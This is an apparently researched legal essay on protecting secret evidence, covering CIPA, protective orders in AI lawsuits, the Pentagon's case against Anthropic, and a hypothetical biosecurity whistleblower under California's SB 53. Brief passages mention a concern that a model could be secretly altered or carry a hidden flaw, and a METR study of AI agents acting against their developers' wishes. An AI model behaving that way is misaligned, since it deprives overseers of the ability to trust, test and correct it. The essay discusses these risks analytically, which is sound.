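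Neither happened. On August 20 Haji Zada gave up her right to contest the case, conceded that she was an "alien terrorist" and agreed to leave the country. Ericksen ordered her removal the same day, and the government deported her to Afghanistan. The court made the documents public on September 11, according to NPR's *Alien Terrorist Removal Court deports legal US resident to Afghanistan* (2026). The government cannot use her admission in criminal proceedings. Attorney General Todd Blanche called the outcome "a win for national security and the rule of law", while her lawyers said her consent did not mean she endorsed the court.

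Her lawyers never saw the classified evidence. The government had asked Ericksen to approve its summary, but as of late August, the Alien Terrorist Removal Court's *Public Filings* listed no order approving it. Her admission reveals little about the strength of the secret evidence, because she was in custody, could not judge her chances, and had an agreement that protected her from having the admission used against her in a prosecution. Ericksen showed that a judge can demand more than the statute requires, but no appeals court has ruled on whether she was right to do so or whether the procedure is constitutional.

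### Should there be a civil version of CIPA?

Civil courts have no uniform way of deciding whether to admit classified evidence or how to handle it. In 2024 the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might consider a version of CIPA for civil cases. Lawmakers had introduced similar bills in the House and Senate in 2009, each called the State Secrets Protection Act, but neither became law. The bills would have limited the state secrets privilege to cases of significant harm and required judges to examine the information itself rather than a description of it. The Attorney General would have had to report each claim of privilege to Congress within 30 days. The Senate bill would also have let a judge order the government to provide an unclassified substitute where possible. If the government refused in a suit against it, the judge would have decided the disputed issue in the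 plaintiff's favor.

*Reynolds* is the best argument for such a law. The widows needed to know why an engine caught fire, and the government wanted to protect electronic equipment. A judge who had to read the report could have looked for a way to disclose the cause of the fire without revealing the equipment, much as judges do with summaries under CIPA. A law would also make officials consider what they would lose by claiming secrecy before they claimed it.

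The main argument against it is that the government can drop a prosecution but cannot drop a suit that somebody else has brought. If the government lost whenever it refused to disclose a secret, plaintiffs could sue over sensitive programs in the hope of a settlement, a civil form of graymail. Criminal defendants can threaten disclosure only after the government has charged them, while almost anyone can file a civil suit. When senators proposed a similar bill in 2008, Attorney General Michael Mukasey objected that the Constitution gives the executive branch the final say over such secrets. Opponents can also point to the A-12 case, where secrets got out despite restrictions on who could see them.

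Even if one accepts all of this, requiring the judge to read the classified evidence and imposing a duty to look for a substitute both seem worth adopting. Neither forces the government to disclose anything to the plaintiff, and a judge can dismiss a weak claim before secrecy comes up. The penalty is harder to design. In a suit for money, deciding an issue against the government costs the Treasury money but keeps the secret safe. In a suit to stop a surveillance program, the same penalty might shut down a lawful program because officials could not defend it in public.

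A penalty aimed at the government also works badly when the suit is between private parties. The government was not originally a defendant in the Jeppesen case and joined it to claim the privilege. Ruling against the company would have punished it for withholding information it had no power to release, while dismissing the suit left the former prisoners without a remedy. A civil version of CIPA could let the judge use a summary of the secret evidence, but if no summary were possible, Congress would still have to decide which private party should lose.

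## How courts examine AI companies' secrets now

Most of what AI developers keep hidden, including model weights, training data and safety tests, is company secrets rather than classified government information. When a private lawsuit involves a company's secret, the judge makes the company show it to the other side's lawyers under a protective order. The judge therefore seldom has to choose which side loses because of the secrecy.

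The law protects much of this material as trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A company cannot refuse to produce evidence merely because it is a trade secret, but a judge can restrict who reads it, where and how.

### The model order in Northern California

The US District Court for the Northern District of California, the federal trial court for San Francisco and Silicon Valley, publishes a template *Stipulated Protective Order* that lawyers can adapt and ask a judge to sign. It is meant for patent cases and others involving highly sensitive secrets. Suppose a small firm called Larch sues a large AI developer for using Larch's patented training method. Larch's lawyers ask for the developer's emails, revenue forecasts and training code. The developer labels each page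 itself, and the label determines who on Larch's side may read that page.

| Label | Example | Readers on Larch's side |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Emails about a product schedule | Outside lawyers, experts, and any officers and employees who need it for the case |
| Attorneys' eyes only | Revenue forecasts | Outside lawyers and approved experts; sometimes an in-house lawyer with no part in competitive decisions |
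| Source code | Training code | Outside lawyers and approved experts |

The stricter labels keep Larch's founder from reading the developer's plans, because he could hardly forget them when setting his own prices. His lawyer can therefore read evidence that he can't, much as under the order in El-Hage's case, though the founder risks only money.

Larch can challenge any label by sending a written notice. The two sides must then discuss the dispute aloud, not by email, within 14 days. If they still disagree, the developer must ask the judge to keep the label no later than 21 days after the notice, and must prove that the material deserves it. A developer that misses the deadline loses the label automatically. The order also prohibits labeling documents indiscriminately, and a judge can punish a company that does so. Nobody can force an intelligence agency to defend a classification this way.

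A party that wants to file a document under seal needs separate permission from the judge, even if the document is already labeled confidential. Using secrets at trial requires another order or agreement.

Before an expert can read the most sensitive material, Larch must tell the developer who the expert is, where he lives, who employs him, who has paid him for work in his field over the past five years and in which cases he has testified. The developer has 14 days to object. If the two sides cannot agree, Larch has to take the dispute to the judge, but the developer must prove that the risk of harm outweighs Larch's need for the expert.

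The template's definition of an expert excludes anyone who has ever worked for either party or for a competitor of either. In a dispute about the most advanced AI models, this could rule out many of the people who know how companies train them, though it may be a reasonable precaution in an industry with thousands of independent engineers. The parties can agree on a looser definition, but the developer has little reason to offer one.

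The template also has an optional rule that bars people who read the other side's technical secrets from helping to write or amend patent applications on the same subject until two years after the case ends. Without this rule, Larch's expert might draft a new patent claim to cover exactly what he had seen in the developer's code.

Larch's lawyers and experts read the code on a secured computer in a locked-down room, usually at the office of the developer's lawyers. The computer is not connected to the internet or any other network. The readers may search the code but may not copy it onto any device. The developer may watch them, but only to make sure they do not record, copy or transmit anything.

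They can ask for paper copies of limited portions they need for a court filing, an expert's report, a deposition or the trial, but not just to read the code more comfortably. If the developer thinks they have asked for too much, Larch has to justify the request. Larch must keep the pages locked up, record who has inspected any of the code and make no scans. After a deposition, the developer takes back any copies the lawyers used that day, and nobody may leave them with the court reporter.

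These rules suit text that a programmer can read and print in short excerpts, but they are awkward for a model's weights, which may be hundreds of billions of numbers that are meaningless when printed. To learn how a model behaves, an expert has to run it, which takes far more computing power than an ordinary office computer has.

### Inspecting OpenAI's training data

Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates, Paul Tremblay and other authors sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, for using their books without permission to train its models. To prove it, they needed to look for the books in the training data. The two sides negotiated an inspection procedure, which a magistrate judge in San Francisco adopted, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). Futurism reported that OpenAI had never before let an outside party see its training data.

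The authors' representatives had to go to OpenAI's San Francisco office and use a computer with no network connection. TechStory reported that they had to sign nondisclosure agreements and could not bring in phones, cameras or their own computers. They could type on a computer that OpenAI supplied, but could not copy any training data into their notes. At the end of each day, they moved the notes to another device while OpenAI's representatives supervised.

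The ban on copying is awkward in a copyright case because the best proof that a book is in the data is its text. A reviewer who finds a chapter can note its location but cannot copy the passage into her notes. The supervised transfer of notes could also reveal what a lawyer is looking for, because the people who watched the notes leave the room worked for the opponent. The Guantanamo lawyers at least had a security officer who was forbidden to reveal what they read or said at the secure facility.

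The New York Times and other newspapers brought similar claims in a federal court in New York. The judge let their side examine ChatGPT's source code, but only in a secure room without internet access, according to the law firm Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). OpenAI gave the newspapers two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) to search the training data.

In November 2024 the newspapers' lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased their clients' programs and search results from one of these machines. The newspapers and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folders and file names, so the newspapers could not use it to trace where their articles had gone into the models. They had to redo about a week of work. Their lawyers said they had no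 reason to believe the erasure was intentional. OpenAI blamed a change to the machine's settings that the newspapers had requested, and denied that any files were lost.

Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the episode shows a weakness in letting the owner of a secret run the place where its opponents inspect it. An honest mistake by the owner's engineers can destroy the opponents' work, and the opponents then have to rely on the owner to explain what happened. Court security officers, by contrast, are not part of the prosecution team.

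Courts sometimes order a company to hand over data rather than only allow its inspection. By February 2025, a court had ordered OpenAI to produce a training dataset called English Colang. Debevoise reported that the judge let OpenAI keep the dataset's size and technical specifications out of the public record. The parties also had to file, under seal, an updated plan for protecting the dataset from hackers. This secrecy might make the dataset harder to steal, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well it is protected.

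Some of the secrets in OpenAI's files belong to its users. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to give the newspapers suing it 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had proposed searching the conversations itself and handing over only those relevant to the case. Wang required the full sample, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026. If OpenAI had done the searching, the newspapers would have had to trust their opponent to recognize the evidence that helped them. Defendants in CIPA cases face the same problem when prosecutors and judges search classified files for them.

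### The trial of Linwei Ding

Trade secrets are harder to protect when the government prosecutes someone for stealing them, because prosecutors must prove that the secrets were real. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from its systems, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. Prosecutors said he uploaded them to a personal account. The documents concerned AI chip technology, and he wanted them for a startup in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

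The documents were Google's, so the rules for protecting them came from 18 U.S.C. 1835, a section of the Economic Espionage Act. It requires the judge to make whatever orders are "necessary and appropriate" to keep trade secrets confidential, as long as they are consistent with the ordinary rules of procedure and evidence. If a judge orders the disclosure of a trade secret, the government can appeal at once, as it can under CIPA. Since 2016, a judge also cannot order disclosure without first letting the owner explain in a sealed filing why the information should stay confidential.

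Unlike CIPA, Section 1835 does not require the defendant to give notice of the secrets he plans to use, does not set a test for substitutes, and does not let the Attorney General forbid disclosure and accept a penalty. The judge therefore has more freedom, and the defendant has a better chance of seeing the original documents.

How much of an alleged trade secret a defendant sees may depend on the charge. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), the defendants were accused of trying to buy the secret process for making the cancer drug Taxol from an undercover FBI agent. The trial judge ordered prosecutors to give the defense the complete documents from the sting. The government appealed under section 1835, and the Third Circuit set the order aside. The charges were attempt and conspiracy, so prosecutors did not have to prove that the documents contained real trade secrets, only that the defendants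 believed they did.

That reasoning does not help prosecutors who charge a completed theft. Jurors must decide whether the information was valuable because it was secret and whether the company took reasonable steps to protect it, which they can hardly do without learning what the information is. A defendant may argue, for example, that thousands of employees could open the files or that a published paper already described the design.

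Judges in such trials can seal exhibits, show them on screens that only the jurors and lawyers can see, or briefly clear the courtroom. Section 1835 does not override the right to a public trial, so a judge who closes the courtroom must still satisfy the test that Judge Ellis applied in Rosen's case. As with Bolton's diaries, the defendant already knew the secrets, so the danger was that a competitor in the public seats would learn them.

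The trial before Judge Vince Chhabria in San Francisco lasted eleven days, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. On January 29, 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He faced up to 15 years in prison for each espionage count and 10 for each trade secrets count. The case shows that a court can try someone for stealing valuable AI secrets without a special statute like CIPA. But the stolen papers described AI chips and systems, which a jury could learn about without anyone bringing a dangerous model into court.

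### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 looked more likely to involve classified evidence. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. Because Hegseth relied on two statutes, Anthropic sued in both a trial court in San Francisco and the D.C. Circuit.

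Both statutes allow for secrecy. The one at issue in San Francisco lets officials make their written determination in classified form, according to the copy on CustomsMobile. The one at issue in Washington, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, goes further by letting judges rely on classified evidence that they may "in no event" release to the company. Under its rules for judicial review, printed in GovInfo's *Title 41—Public Contracts*, the government gives any such evidence only to the judges, while the company receives the unclassified evidence, except privileged or otherwise protected material.

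The Act does not require an unclassified summary or provide for cleared counsel, so its procedure is harsher than the one in al-Hela's habeas case. Such a procedure makes some sense for a foreign supplier suspected of working with a hostile intelligence service, but it fits Anthropic badly because the Pentagon had granted the company Top Secret clearances after vetting it for 18 months.

The government does not seem to have needed these powers. In the San Francisco case, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that a four-page memorandum contained the government's entire rationale. In the memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during military operations. In Washington, the public docket showed no sealed or classified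 filing through April 22, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Anthropic still had trouble learning the case against it, which shows that the government can withhold its reasons from a company for a while without classifying them. The notice Anthropic received on March 4 gave no factual basis for the designation. The company sued on March 9 and first saw Michael's memorandum on March 19, hours before the government's first response was due in Washington, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026).

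The main technical question was whether Anthropic could still access or control a model after the military had installed it. Parloff, who covered the hearing for the website Lawfare, reported that both sides agreed Lin could decide the case on the written record. Anthropic submitted sworn statements that an installed model does not change on its own, and that the company cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The government did not rebut the statements and backed away from its claim that Anthropic had hidden access, and nobody had to inspect Claude's weights or code.

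That would have been harder if the government had pressed a concern it raised later in the case, that Anthropic might secretly change a model's behavior before delivering it. Sworn statements about access cannot show whether a model already contains a hidden flaw. But government and outside testers examined each new version, and Lin noted that the Pentagon had not explained in its record why such testing would be inadequate.

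On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the court found "ample support" for the decision. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the statutory definition of a supply chain risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

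Both courts had Michael's memorandum, so hidden evidence probably does not explain why they disagreed. They applied different statutes and gave the Pentagon different amounts of deference. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it stressed its reluctance to manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

### A locked room and a SCIF

The room where Larch's lawyers read source code is a little like a SCIF, although the rules governing the two rooms differ more than the rooms themselves do. In both, people leave their phones outside and work on a computer with no internet connection.

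| Question | Commercial protective order | Classified evidence in a SCIF |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is secret? | The company labels its own material, and a judge can remove the label | The executive branch decides, and a judge cannot overrule it |
| Who vets the readers? | The company reviews experts and can object, and a judge settles disputes | The government investigates lawyers, experts and court staff before they get clearances |
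| What can a breach cost? | Court sanctions or contempt, a lawsuit, and prosecution for deliberate theft | Contempt, loss of clearance, and prosecution under the secrecy laws |

Commercial protective orders are fairer to the side that lacks the secret than the rules for classified evidence are. Larch can make the developer justify a confidentiality label to a judge who can remove it. Larch's outside lawyers need no background check, so it does not have to replace them or wait months for a clearance. The opposing side does some of the vetting under both systems, but a company that objects to an expert has to persuade a judge with evidence about that person.

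This openness comes with weaker security. A law firm has no background investigation that would reveal a paralegal's debt to a foreign agent, and its inspection room need not have an alarm that summons armed guards. The precautions mainly guard against an opponent who might copy something useful, and they would probably not stop an intelligence service.

Under the model order, someone who discloses protected material by mistake must immediately tell its owner, try to retrieve every copy, explain the order to whoever received the material and ask them to sign a promise to obey it. These steps may be enough when a paralegal emails a revenue forecast to the wrong lawyer, but if a stranger has already copied a model's weights, asking them to sign a promise will not recover the copy.

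## What AI safety disputes would need

An ordinary protective order relies on a court's ability to repair the harm from a leak. If a company's founder gets hold of a rival's revenue forecast, the rival can try to prove its losses and collect damages. But if a file that would help someone make a biological weapon leaks, the people it hurts may have no connection to the lawsuit, and paying damages to the company that owned the file would not help them. The order also depends on readers fearing punishment by the judge, which would not deter a foreign intelligence service.

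A judge deciding how to protect AI evidence should therefore ask whom a leak would hurt and whether anyone could undo the damage.

### Sorting the evidence by harm

| Evidence | Whom a leak would hurt | Protection that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Business plans | The company | Commercial protective order |
| Internal safety reports | Mostly the company, sometimes the public | Commercial order, plus a secure room for any dangerous passages |
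| Results of dangerous-capability tests | The public | Secure room, vetted readers and a neutral custodian |
| Model weights | The company and the public, with no way to undo it | The weights stay where they are, and experts question the model |

Disclosing a company's business plans is no more dangerous in a lawsuit about AI safety than in any other lawsuit. A company that claims disclosing something like a hiring forecast would endanger the public should have to explain how.

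Internal safety reports are harder to sort because one page may contain an embarrassment, a trade secret and a real hazard. A recent example comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Between August and October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

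METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details might help rival developers move faster. It may have been worried about ordinary competition, the danger of a faster race, or both.

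Without deciding which, a court could let the other side's lawyers and a vetted expert read the evidence under the strictest commercial confidentiality label, while keeping it from the public. METR's staff had seen the redacted material, so the redactions mainly affected METR's readers. But a judge can order such access only if somebody sues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorsed the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic instead.

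Companies do not always need to redact so much. METR had earlier studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it identifies, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

The results of dangerous-capability tests need more protection, though not every part does. The score is usually harmless to disclose and may be all a jury needs. The questions are more sensitive because they show what the testers consider difficult, and the model's answers may themselves be dangerous. A judge can put the score in the public record and keep the answers in a room as secure as a SCIF.

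Classifying the answers would bring guards and background checks, but the executive order allows it only for information that the government owns, controls or has produced. A company's own test results usually do not qualify. Classification would also remove one of the best features of commercial protective orders, the judge's power to overrule the secrecy label.

Model weights are what a foreign intelligence service would most want to steal, so full classification would suit the threat. But the same ownership condition applies, and few lawsuits are likely to require anyone to copy the weights. Leaving them on the company's machines is safer. California also requires large developers to publish their practices for securing unreleased weights and to follow them, so an order to copy a model to a law office could force a company to depart from those practices.

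### A dismissed employee

Suppose Nora Feld, a biologist, tests models for a large California developer called Alder. In February she asks a new model 50 questions about biological weapons, and outside specialists judge 31 of its answers to be as good as an expert's. Alder releases the model in March. In its public report, Alder writes, "Biological risk remained within acceptable limits," and blacks out the next paragraph. Feld writes to the state attorney general. In May Alder fires her, citing poor work, and she sues.

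Feld relies on SB 53, which California passed in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. SB 53 also protects employees who assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model will give expert-level help with a biological weapon. Such an employee may report a danger to the attorney general if she has reasonable cause to believe it is specific and substantial. Feld must show that her report contributed to her dismissal. If she does, Alder must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons.

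The judge should first decide how much of the secret material the case requires. Feld has to prove only that she had reasonable cause to think the model was dangerous. Her emails, the test score and Alder's personnel file may be enough to prove that, in which case no juror needs to read the 31 answers.

Alder could make the content of the answers relevant by arguing that they contained nothing a reader could not find in a textbook. SB 53 allows this argument because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form. Someone would then have to compare the answers with published sources, much as the jurors in Rosen would have compared alleged secrets with news reports. A witness who explained which step was new might reveal the most dangerous fact in the case, so the judge would need stronger precautions.

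**Custody.** SB 53 requires Alder to keep the unredacted version of its public report for five years. But the company may have retrained the model since February, so the judge should immediately order it to preserve the version Feld tested, along with the test settings. Alder should also give the court a hash, a short code computed from the model's files that would almost certainly change if anyone altered them. The test transcripts should go to a secure room run by a neutral custodian. When OpenAI supplied the machines for its opponents' search, they lost a week's work because of an error.

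**Lawyers and experts.** Feld's lawyers cannot apply for security clearances, because the government grants those for access to classified information. The custodian could instead arrange private background checks on terms like Judge Sand's, under which the judge would make the final decision and Alder's lawyers would learn nothing about the applications. Feld must also be able to see the evidence, because an "attorneys' eyes only" label would stop her from explaining her own test to her lawyers, even though she already knows what is in it.

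Alder says Feld's result is misleading because she had switched off the model's safeguards, and the public version refuses questions like hers. Feld's expert can check this without receiving the weights. The preserved model runs on Alder's machines, a neutral operator enters the questions from the secure room, and the answers go into a sealed log.

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the operator asks each question 20 times with the safeguards off and 20 times with them on. If the model gives an expert-level answer to a typical question 14 times without safeguards and once with them, the results would support both Feld's finding and Alder's claim that the safeguards mostly work. Alder's trial lawyers should not see the log until Feld's side decides to use it, because the questions would reveal her strategy. The judge can forbid Alder's engineers from watching the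 exchange on their own machines, but may struggle to verify that they obey.

AI safety disputes would need a fair public summary. It would say that specialists rated 31 of 50 answers as good as an expert's, that the safeguards were off, and how the model performed with them on. Alder would probably prefer its sentence about acceptable limits, so someone who has read the original needs to check the summary against it.

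According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

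The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider who read only the public version would have had more trouble reaching that conclusion.

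If Alder refuses to hand over the transcripts, the judge can treat it as established that Feld had reasonable cause for alarm. This penalty matches what Feld loses by not having the transcripts, just as Judge Brinkema's penalty matched what Moussaoui had lost in his case. Alder can still argue that it would have fired her anyway.

Alder might gladly accept the penalty, because it could keep the test results out of court by losing or settling the case. Feld's lost pay is a small expense for a large developer, which SB 53 defines as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The state's penalty for misleading the public about catastrophic risk is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of that revenue. However, SB 53 forbids a contract that would stop Feld from reporting the danger to the attorney general. The judge could also let the attorney general read the sealed evidence,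 since only that office can sue for the state's penalty.

Feld would have a weaker case under New York's RAISE Act, a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. It has no whistleblower protections, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the law also does not create a right for private parties to sue over violations.

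### Where the comparison with CIPA breaks down

The CIPA test for a fair substitute works well enough in Feld's case, but much of the rest of the Act does not. The first problem is that Alder, the defendant, also decides which evidence is secret. Prosecutors are in a somewhat similar position, since they belong to the same executive branch that classifies documents, but classification at least has official standards, including a ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment.

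SB 53 and the RAISE Act give developers a lot of discretion over what they publish. Both state laws let a developer make redactions needed to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, but only as far as those same concerns allow. These provisions govern published documents and do not address whether a developer may withhold the same passages from a court, so a judge should not treat them as a privilege.

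The remedy is to make Alder defend each label before the judge, who would have advice from a neutral expert, and to remove the label if Alder misses the deadline. But wrongly releasing instructions for a weapon might get people killed, which is worse than losing one company money by releasing its trade secret. Most judges would therefore probably accept a doubtful claim of danger, so this remedy may reveal less than intended.

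A private suit also has no indictment to dismiss, so the judge cannot use CIPA's usual penalty for withholding evidence. Dismissing Feld's case would reward Alder for withholding it. Deciding a disputed fact in Feld's favor is better, but it would be unfair to Alder if the government had forbidden the disclosure.

That could become more common if Congress passes the SAFE AI Act, which the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced in November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which would probably bring more disputes about model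 behavior into court.

If Feld runs a test for Alder, the results are a company secret that a judge can order Alder to hand over. If a government evaluator runs the same test, the government has produced the information and may be able to classify it. Officials could then claim the state secrets privilege and remove the results from her lawsuit.

Congress could prevent this by requiring an unclassified summary of any government test that a court needs. But evaluators may use real weapons secrets to write their questions, and even a summary might reveal some of them. Two competing Senate and House bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent organizations for testing, which might leave less for the government to classify. Both bills and the SAFE AI Act are still proposals, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

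CIPA also assumes that the evidence already exists, so the defendant can list it before trial. Feld's expert cannot list answers that the model has not yet given, and each new answer may be hazardous. The judge could approve types of question in advance and treat every answer as secret until a reviewer has read it. The Guantanamo orders treat prisoners' statements this way and set deadlines for the privilege team. A court handling AI evidence would need deadlines too, because a temporary secrecy label is easy to leave in place.

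This procedure would slow questioning, because an expert who gets a surprising answer may have to wait for approval to ask a follow-up. Letting experts question the model freely within an approved subject would help, but it would also increase the chance that the model produces something nobody wanted to create.

Finally, few judges or lawyers could tell whether Feld's test was sound, though a judge can read and understand Ruth Keller's cable. The judge could appoint a neutral expert, whom both sides' experts could question. The neutral expert would need Alder's working papers as well as its final report. For an earlier review of its claims, Anthropic showed METR five passages redacted from the public version, an internal review and some of its monitoring results, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

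Outside auditors might also provide expertise. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The accord called for independent audits, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House later gave developers until December 31 to hire outside auditors.

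An auditor who had examined Alder's model before Feld sued could be a useful witness, but Alder would have hired that auditor and might be a valuable client. METR avoided the payment problem at Anthropic, but it still depended on the company for access and had to accept its redactions. A court-appointed expert would be more independent, but the judge may simply adopt that expert's opinion, so both sides need experts able to challenge it.

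### Whether existing tools are enough

A judge could probably order most of what Feld's case requires without a new statute. Courts already seal documents, restrict who may read them, appoint experts and penalize parties that withhold evidence. They have handled disputes over OpenAI's training data and Google's chip designs this way. The civil version of CIPA that the Congressional Research Service has suggested would not cover Alder's own test results, because they are not classified.

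New secrecy rules could also help companies more than the public. A manager who wants to hide a bad test result would rather tell a judge that releasing it would endanger the public than that it would embarrass the company, though both may be true. If a statute created a category for hazardous AI evidence, companies would have a reason to put as much as possible into it, and an employee like Feld would face more delay and expense before anyone considered her claim.

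These are good reasons not to create a new privilege, but they do less to justify leaving each judge to improvise. SB 53 lets an employee seek an emergency order in the superior court of the county where the violation allegedly occurred. That court may have no secure room, no budget for one and no list of suitable experts. The Guantanamo judges were still revising their protective orders two decades after the first one, and a dismissed employee cannot wait that long.

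Courts could publish a model order for hazardous AI evidence, as the federal court in Northern California does for source code, and share a few secure rooms and a list of vetted experts. The order should require the company to justify keeping the evidence secret, set deadlines for rulings and provide for a public summary. If AI companies paid for the rooms, they would be funding the place where their opponents prepare, as the Justice Department does in criminal cases. The courts would therefore need to control the money and choose the staff.
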